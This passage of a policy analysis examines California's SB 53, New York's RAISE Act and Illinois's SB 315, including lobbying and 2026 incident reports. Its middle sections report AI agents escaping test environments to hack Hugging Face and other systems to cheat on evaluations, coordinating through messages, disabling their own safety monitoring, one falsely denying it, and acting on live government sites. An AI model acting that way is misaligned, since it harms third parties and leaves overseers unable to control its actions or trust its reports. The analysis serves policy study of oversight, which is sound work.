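| Revenue that brings in the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Opponents, not named |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million | Opponents, not named |

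Some of the requests closely match the final law. In July the coalition asked that companies be able to rely on their existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of evaluations and outside involvement, and the final law has nearly the same provision. But none of the industry letters quoted in the committee's two analyses includes a request to end the audits. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper later asked for records, a legislative committee withheld any direct communication with him or his staff, according to the newspaper's article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

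Industry did not get everything it wanted. The coalition had asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. The committee offered 30 days for minor first violations, but the final law has no grace period. The coalition also opposed defining the covered companies by their size. This objection had expert support, since Bommasani and colleagues had warned that small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build powerful models, but the revenue test stayed. The final law also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, whereas the July text required only that it "implement" the framework.

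### Scientific doubt, lobbying and the threat of a second veto

Expert disagreement cannot by itself explain why California has no limits on frontier models. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when scientists were at least as divided as they were a year later, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 are also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed later. SB 53 also selects models by computing power. It ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, and its main duties leave out even more of the smaller companies he had worried about. A governor could reasonably accept a badly aimed duty to publish but refuse a badly aimed ban on release, because the duty does much less damage. But if that was his reason, he objected to how strict SB 1047 was, as the companies did.

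Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against the 2024 bill, and OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in the state capital that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Transformer concludes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". That may be right, but lobbying before a veto does not prove that it caused the veto, and Transformer favours regulation. Newsom clearly had the industry's importance to the state in mind, since he pointed out near the start of his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

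A second veto was a real possibility in 2025. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* raised that prospect even after the final vote, and described a letter that did not mention SB 53 but urged Newsom, on OpenAI's behalf, to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" in regulation. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had already vetoed one of his AI bills, and the governor's office took part in the talks over the amendments. This probably affected the text, though no public document shows Newsom demanding a particular cut.

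The late amendments are the best evidence of what shaped the law. If experts disagree because the evidence is thin, a government that takes the disagreement seriously should want audits, reports of stolen weights, and notice when a model first reaches a danger threshold, because all three would produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had called independent assessment of risk essential to a fuller evidence base, although the audits would have checked only whether companies followed their own protocols. Within about two months, California removed the requirements for audits and threshold reports and narrowed the one for reporting theft. The committee cited no scientific finding that had made these measures less useful. Scientific doubt cannot explain the changes, but pressure from opponents can, and the committee gives that explanation itself.

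Lack of staff is a weaker explanation. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year when the bill still made it responsible for incident reports, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047's new board would probably have cost more, but Newsom did not mention cost in his veto.

The most plausible account is that lobbying and the governor's caution ended the attempt to impose limits, and that the experts' disagreement then made disclosure a respectable alternative that many of them could support. Bengio reviewed the report that Li co-led, though the two disagreed about the danger of AI. Anthropic backed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's technical mandates. Opponents then made the disclosure rules weaker than the experts had proposed.

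### Holding companies to their own promises

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it holds companies only to standards they write themselves. *California's newly signed AI law* objects that it requires disclosure but no safety testing, and that its enforcement is weaker than SB 1047's. The Assembly committee agreed that the law prescribes no particular standard, and that companies need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a legal incentive to promise very little in it.

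Senator Scott Wiener and the bill's sponsors replied that the bill was meant to work this way. His office presented it as carrying out the recommendations of leading experts. The Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, argued that the leading companies had already made most of these commitments voluntarily, but that nothing required them to tell the public how they managed the risks or to report serious incidents. Anthropic added that without such requirements, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The legislature wrote into the law that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

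This argument is convincing for companies that already have demanding frameworks, because SB 53 turns their promises into legal duties and rivals can no longer gain an advantage by publishing nothing. It is less convincing for a company that starts with a vague framework. The committee hoped outside experts would expose false claims by testing models against the published thresholds. But the final law gives outsiders no right to examine a model and lacks the legal protection for independent evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues had suggested.

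SB 53 lets a company weaken even a demanding safety commitment. If its new model is about to cross one of its own danger thresholds, the company can raise the threshold and proceed, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The public would at least learn of the change, but the law gives the state no power to reverse it.

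## How California's law fared in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The duty to publish a safety framework changed little for the leading companies at first, because many developers had already published one voluntarily. It is harder to tell whether companies reported incidents as the law requires. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, which gives the public a right to see state documents. The first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. During the law's first year, outsiders could therefore judge it only by information that came out in other ways, and a great deal came out from July onwards.

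### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Two of its models had left their testing environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. They also worked together by leaving each other messages, without human involvement.

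The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office filed against OpenAI in November. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

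That delay shows that any reporting duty is limited by what a company notices. SB 53 does not require developers to watch their models closely enough during testing to notice an escape.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is a few words in the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

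OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Nothing reported about Hugging Face comes near the law's threshold for a catastrophe either.

It is less clear whether the episode counts as the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its own developer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but that does not necessarily mean they deceived OpenAI. The company could also have pointed out that the episode began in a test. The state could have answered that the law excuses only tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and that nobody designed this one to provoke an escape.

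To be reportable, the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the most awkward condition for a law meant to inform a scientific dispute, because a developer has to answer the disputed question before it knows whether it must hand over evidence about it. LeCun and Bengio, for example, would disagree about whether the break-in showed a higher risk. A company whose experts are less worried will therefore have less to report.

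This was contrary to the legislature's intent. In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature called timely reporting "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of emerging risks. European officials did hear about the break-in from OpenAI, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance.

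### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier, should go further. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would catch a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

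Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a suspicion about OpenAI's motive from Darren Kimura, a technology chief executive, who said that a large company may already have the systems and money to absorb the cost of such rules, while its competitors may not. The request could also help OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors a month after its models hacked another company. OpenAI had just said that its new safeguards, which came with a pause in some work on a model with dangerous hacking skills, caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for safeguards has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay for them too.

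The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some rivals more than others. If the legislature kept SB 53's revenue threshold, the new duties would apply to companies such as Google and Meta, which can afford them, but not to most start-ups. The proposal also addressed a real weakness in SB 53, because monitoring during development might have caught the July attack while it was happening, and none of the law's existing duties would have.

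### The cases that came to light

The Hugging Face break-in was the first of its kind that the public heard about, but an earlier one had occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to warn Australia, and the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

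*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later the company described two more recent cases, covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

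The false denial is much closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack is, because the agent misled its own developer about monitoring. Even so, OpenAI had to report it only if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report, the exemption from the Public Records Act would keep it out of public view.

Other developers had cases too. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new AI task force then declared that developers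 must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so.

On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These cases vary widely in seriousness, and a single label such as "loss of control" hides differences like the one between getting past a paywall and attacking a health database.

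GovAI says the public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into, and the AI developers themselves. Since several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, GovAI concludes that those duties have important gaps. It also finds that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

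### What the subpoenas produced

State attorneys general sought information from OpenAI directly rather than wait for better reporting rules. A coalition of fifteen states demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In August Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, over what its attorney general called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By the end of September California had opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball,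 *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

On 16 November Bonta sued. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, he alleges, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. He also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

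If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI's published cases in mid-October covered less than a quarter of the total. The two counts may use different definitions, since a company could reasonably leave trivial escapes out of a public list. But only the company can say what it left out, and disclosure rules are meant to solve this problem.

OpenAI disputes the claim that it hid its failures. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to its detailed technical report, an independent report it commissioned and published, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. Other companies' disclosures support the claim that the problem is common, but they do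 not resolve the complaint about the missing records, which a court can settle by examining what OpenAI handed over.

Bonta sued under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking the court to order changes, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but these may not be part of the published framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The general laws also let him challenge OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing as misleading, whether or not SB 53 required those assurances.

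Bonta's complaint draws on both scientific camps. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. This is very close to LeCun's diagnosis. But he also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is closer to Bengio's. Bonta can use both because careless testing is a fault on either view. For the same reason, the incidents did little to bring the camps together, though they gave the state a strong reason to act.

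### Two new laws and an executive order

The legislature had meanwhile started to add the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on 9 September. It creates a state system for certifying *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. The state must certify such bodies by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

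Newsom also signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 version of the bill that the California State Senate analysed required auditors to enrol, pay a fee and describe their methods before carrying out a "covered audit", meaning one that state law requires. SB 53 requires no audits, so under that definition AB 1405 would apply to auditors of frontier models only if another law required such audits.

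Certification alone will not make the checkers independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, The Next Web reports. It spent them on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This reliance on OpenAI shows how hard it is to examine a leading developer without its help, though it doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong. A company could make an unwelcome inquiry very expensive by refusing to help.

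On 18 September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He told the Government Operations Agency, the department responsible for the two new laws, to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to have the first steps of the auditor register in place by 1 December 2027. He also gave it until 16 November 2026 to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

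- placing verification organisations inside the labs of large developers for regular audits and evaluations;
- independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would keep testing;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents, covering the kinds of loss of control that companies had recently reported.

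The last item amounts to admitting that the definition had failed. The kill switch was a bigger reversal. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

### What the state's experts recommended

Newsom released the agency's advice, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts helped with it: Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the result.

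The agency wants the state, rather than the companies, to set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would check whether developers meet them during training, development and deployment. This testing would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped, which a check just before release would miss.

Companies would also have to prepare plans for containing and shutting down a dangerous model, have outsiders verify the plans, and report more kinds of incident. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The power would therefore be a last resort, and it would depend on the wider reporting duty because the state could use it only if it knew about the problem.

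The most novel proposal is a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of reactions, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI described this as a ban. The governor's office calls it an authority to cap, which leaves officials to decide when and how strictly to use it.

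None of this was law at the end of November.

| Measure | Status | Next date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Law (SB 53) | First annual incident summary due in 2027 |
| State certification of verification organisations | Law (SB 813) | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct | Law (AB 1405) | First steps due by 1 December 2027 |
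| Minimum safety standards set by the state | Recommendation | None |
| Compulsory independent testing at every stage | Recommendation | None |
| Wider incident reporting | Recommendation | None |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Recommendation | None |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommendation | None |

The empty dates matter because inaction would leave SB 53 as it is, including the definition that excluded Hugging Face. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor, promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session before then. Bullock was encouraged that the agency had left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organisations, but the METR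 inquiry suggests that these will be among the hardest choices. The governor's office picked these reactions to publicise the plan, so they can't be used to judge how much opposition it will meet.

Newsom's change of position had more than one likely cause. In 2024 he had asked for an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and by September 2026 he could cite actual break-ins. But he asked his experts whether particular changes to the law were feasible and likely to work, not how probable a catastrophe was or whether Bengio or LeCun was right. The state moved towards substantive limits while the scientific question was still open, which suggests that the question had never been the main obstacle to such limits.

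Politics had changed as well. Johnson reports that Newsom, widely expected to run for president, promoted the recommendations in Washington and contrasted them with Donald Trump's reliance on the companies. As a departing governor, Newsom can also recommend strict rules and leave Becerra to get them past the industry.

### A first step or two lost years?

In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a "critical first step". They argue that it eases the evidence dilemma by producing information for later policy, and they credit it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. But they think California still needs better evaluation of models, fuller reports of serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement.

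Some of the writers have a stake in this judgement. Singer, the lead writer, and Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 expert report that proposed "trust but verify", so they are partly assessing their own idea. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and another member of the writing group now works at the state office that receives incident reports. These ties are a reason to examine the evidence for the law's success closely, and so far there is little of it. The writers describe how hypothetical risks became documented ones during SB 53's first year, but none of the incidents that most changed California's policy is known to have come to light through an SB 53 report.

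Nobody outside the state government knows what the confidential reports contain, so a defender of the law could argue that it worked better than it looked. The summaries of risk from internal use, in particular, may have been informative. The first public summary of incidents will help to show whether the defender is right. If companies filed few reports in a year with dozens of known escapes, that argument will be hard to maintain.

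Wiener, who takes a harsher view, now thinks California should have kept his original bill, SB 1047, Pho reports. On this view, the state spent two years collecting too little information and then, after a series of break-ins, returned to much the same ideas: outside auditors, standards from a public body and the ability to shut a model down. The dates support this view, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and the legislature cannot take up Becerra's version before 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

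It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the July attack. The bill's release ban would not have applied, because the agents escaped during testing. A shutdown switch helps only if a company knows its models have escaped, and OpenAI didn't know for days. Stronger cybersecurity might have helped, though the bill's safeguards were mainly meant to prevent theft rather than escape.

Wiener's case is much stronger on reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in met that test, but the absence of injuries would not have excused it from reporting. So the veto may have deprived California of more evidence than protection, even though the policy's defenders present it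 as a way of gathering evidence.

Within four months of OpenAI's disclosure, California had two new laws on outside checking, a lawsuit and a plan for substantive limits. But this quick response was largely due to luck, because the agents attacked a company that noticed the intrusion and told OpenAI. In the Medicare case, the government whose system an agent had breached heard nothing for about three months.

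## New York and Illinois: how a release ban was dropped and audits were added

New York's legislature, like California's, voted to limit frontier models. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with wording from SB 53, California's disclosure law. Illinois then used much of the same wording and added yearly independent audits, which California and New York had considered and dropped.

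### What New York's legislature passed

The June text, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model's conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban covered both releasing a model and using it within the company, with exceptions for training and testing. New York's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which would have given the state a real chance of stopping a dangerous release.

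The ban would have brought the scientists' dispute into court. The bill did not say how large a risk was unreasonable, so a judge might have had to choose between witnesses who disagreed as deeply as LeCun and Bengio do. Hochul could reasonably have rejected the ban for this reason, but she did not give it in her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. She called the changes "certain clarifications" and said that published frameworks would promote transparency.

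### What the governor removed

Industry groups such as NetChoice had lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost. By November they were pressing Hochul to reject it (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025)). In December she sent back a copy with the original text crossed out and SB 53 inserted almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version removed key provisions that the industry opposed (Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025)).

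The sponsors had already dropped parts of their bill before the June vote. Their March version, also titled New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included audits and whistleblower protections. The final column below follows the replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Hochul signed in March 2026.

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law |
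| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Company describes how it reviews risks before release |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Same | Published summary of results |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
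| Highest fine, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not provided |

Legislators won some concessions in the negotiations, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe only how they approach those risks. The final law also lowered the threshold for catastrophe from 100 casualties to more than 50.

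The faster deadline matters less than it seems, because New York also copied California's definition of an incident. Under the June text, a failure of a company's controls would have counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final law, like SB 53, leaves out most near misses, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under it either.

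### What takes effect in January 2027

Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Nobody may develop or operate a large company's frontier model in New York without a current registration. The office asks for owners, addresses and contacts, but does not judge whether the model is safe, as a licensing body might.

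Large developers also pay for the regulatory office that Hochul secured, but she did not give it the power to stop a release. This weakens the argument that governments choose disclosure because they cannot afford specialists.

The office receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from companies' internal use of models. Both are exempt from New York's public records law. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law. As in California, the legislature does not have to respond, and companies can keep releasing models if it does not.

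New York can improve its law without a new vote because the office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might ask for reports of near misses, although a company could argue that the legislature deliberately defined incidents more narrowly.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act mostly follows California's, with New York's 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration starts in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

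According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must check whether the company complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, lists ten subjects in that part that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, protections and security, and requires the company to follow its framework. The same part also covers transparency reports and false statements about risk.

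The auditor therefore measures the company mainly against its own framework. The bill mentions "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to conduct an audit, not how safe a model must be. The auditor should catch a company that promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test, but a company that promises very little can pass. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the law, although an auditor could examine how the company identifies incidents, because the framework has to describe that process.

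The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the bill, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The company can require that the auditor read sensitive material only on company premises, and it can restrict note-taking. The auditor still has a legal right to documents, which METR did not have when it investigated OpenAI.

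Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The Illinois audit clause closely follows the one in New York's first bill, which would have let the attorney general read the full report on request. The Illinois bill gives officials access "with redactions" but also exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public release, so it is unclear whether they can insist on seeing everything the auditor found.

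These audits will make companies' statements more reliable, but they will not do much to settle the argument between Bengio and LeCun. An audit can confirm that a company ran all its promised tests without showing whether those tests can detect a model that might escape control. The first reports also cannot appear before 2028, more than two years after California passed SB 53.

### Why the laws look alike

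Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says SB 315 was modelled on the laws in California and New York. All three use the same thresholds for computing power, company revenue and catastrophic risk, and the Illinois bill has the same four kinds of incident. The Illinois legislature copied this definition of an incident and passed the bill before the Hugging Face break-in became public, which was the first known case in which the definition failed.

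When a state copies another state's law, its legislators get a text that has already made it through one round of lobbying and one governor's review, and companies can reuse documents they have already written. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the match with California's law as a step towards reducing "patchwork policy". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most burdensome state bills had failed while bills that matched industry practice became law.

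The wish for uniform rules explains the similarity between the laws better than it explains their disclosure requirements, since states could have copied a release ban just as easily. They copied SB 53, which was supported by an expert report that treated disagreement as a reason to gather evidence. Disagreement among experts therefore probably influenced New York and Illinois indirectly, through the text they borrowed.

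Expert disagreement cannot explain Hochul's rewrite, because she and New York's legislators faced the same scientific dispute within six months of each other. The legislators voted for the release ban, and Hochul removed it without citing a change in the evidence. Lobbying and the existence of a milder law in California explain the difference better. Some supporters of disclosure don't rely on expert disagreement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

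Illinois fits the uniformity explanation less well, since its audits made the rules less uniform. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that industry was divided over SB 315, with OpenAI backing it and trade groups opposing it. Still, the Illinois law seems to have much in common with those of the other two states, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit as the most significant difference.

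### Federal attempts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. *Pre-emption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised.

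The administration has tried to get around this. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting parts of laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. At the end of November it was still an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

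The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a version based on giving people notice, before any court had decided the suits. The privacy group said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, but states with information duties now know that they may have to pay to defend them in court.

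Congress is a more serious threat to state AI laws because it clearly can override them. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban in June 2026. Their draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

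Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois chose these duties as the moderate option. On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. Her version has better prospects once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but Congress would still have to decide who judges whether a state law is stronger.

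The states have prepared for a federal law. New York's office may let companies meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and the Illinois bill has a similar provision that also requires equivalent audits. Neither provision would protect a state's law if Congress overrode it with a weaker one.

### Compelled disclosure and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the federal government to argue that the RAISE Act compels speech by forcing companies to adopt a state's "ideological" safety standards, and that New York is in effect regulating business in other states. The second argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California keep animal welfare rules for pork sold there,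 although most of the pigs were raised elsewhere (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*).

States rely mainly on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) to answer compelled-speech objections. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to say that clients might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, a state can generally require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to apply this lenient test to California's rule that pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

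Two federal appeals rulings from 2024 are closer to AI reporting. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, judges blocked a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The companies would have shown the assessments only to the state, on request, but the judges held that California was still compelling the companies to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same appeals court blocked a duty on social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. These decisions bind federal courts in California, but not those in New York or Illinois.

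Expert disagreement gives states a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but it also makes a company's estimate of catastrophic risk look less "uncontroversial". The states can answer that they do not tell companies what to conclude, and that the risks of a firm's own product are a more ordinary subject for disclosure than its views on hate speech. Courts may accept that, but duties to report plain facts, such as when an agent entered another company's servers, should still be easier to defend than duties to judge how likely a catastrophe is. A state that dropped the requirement to show "materially increased catastrophic risk" from its definition of an incident would probably get more reports and have a stronger case in court.

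## The European Union's documentation and incident duties for the most capable models

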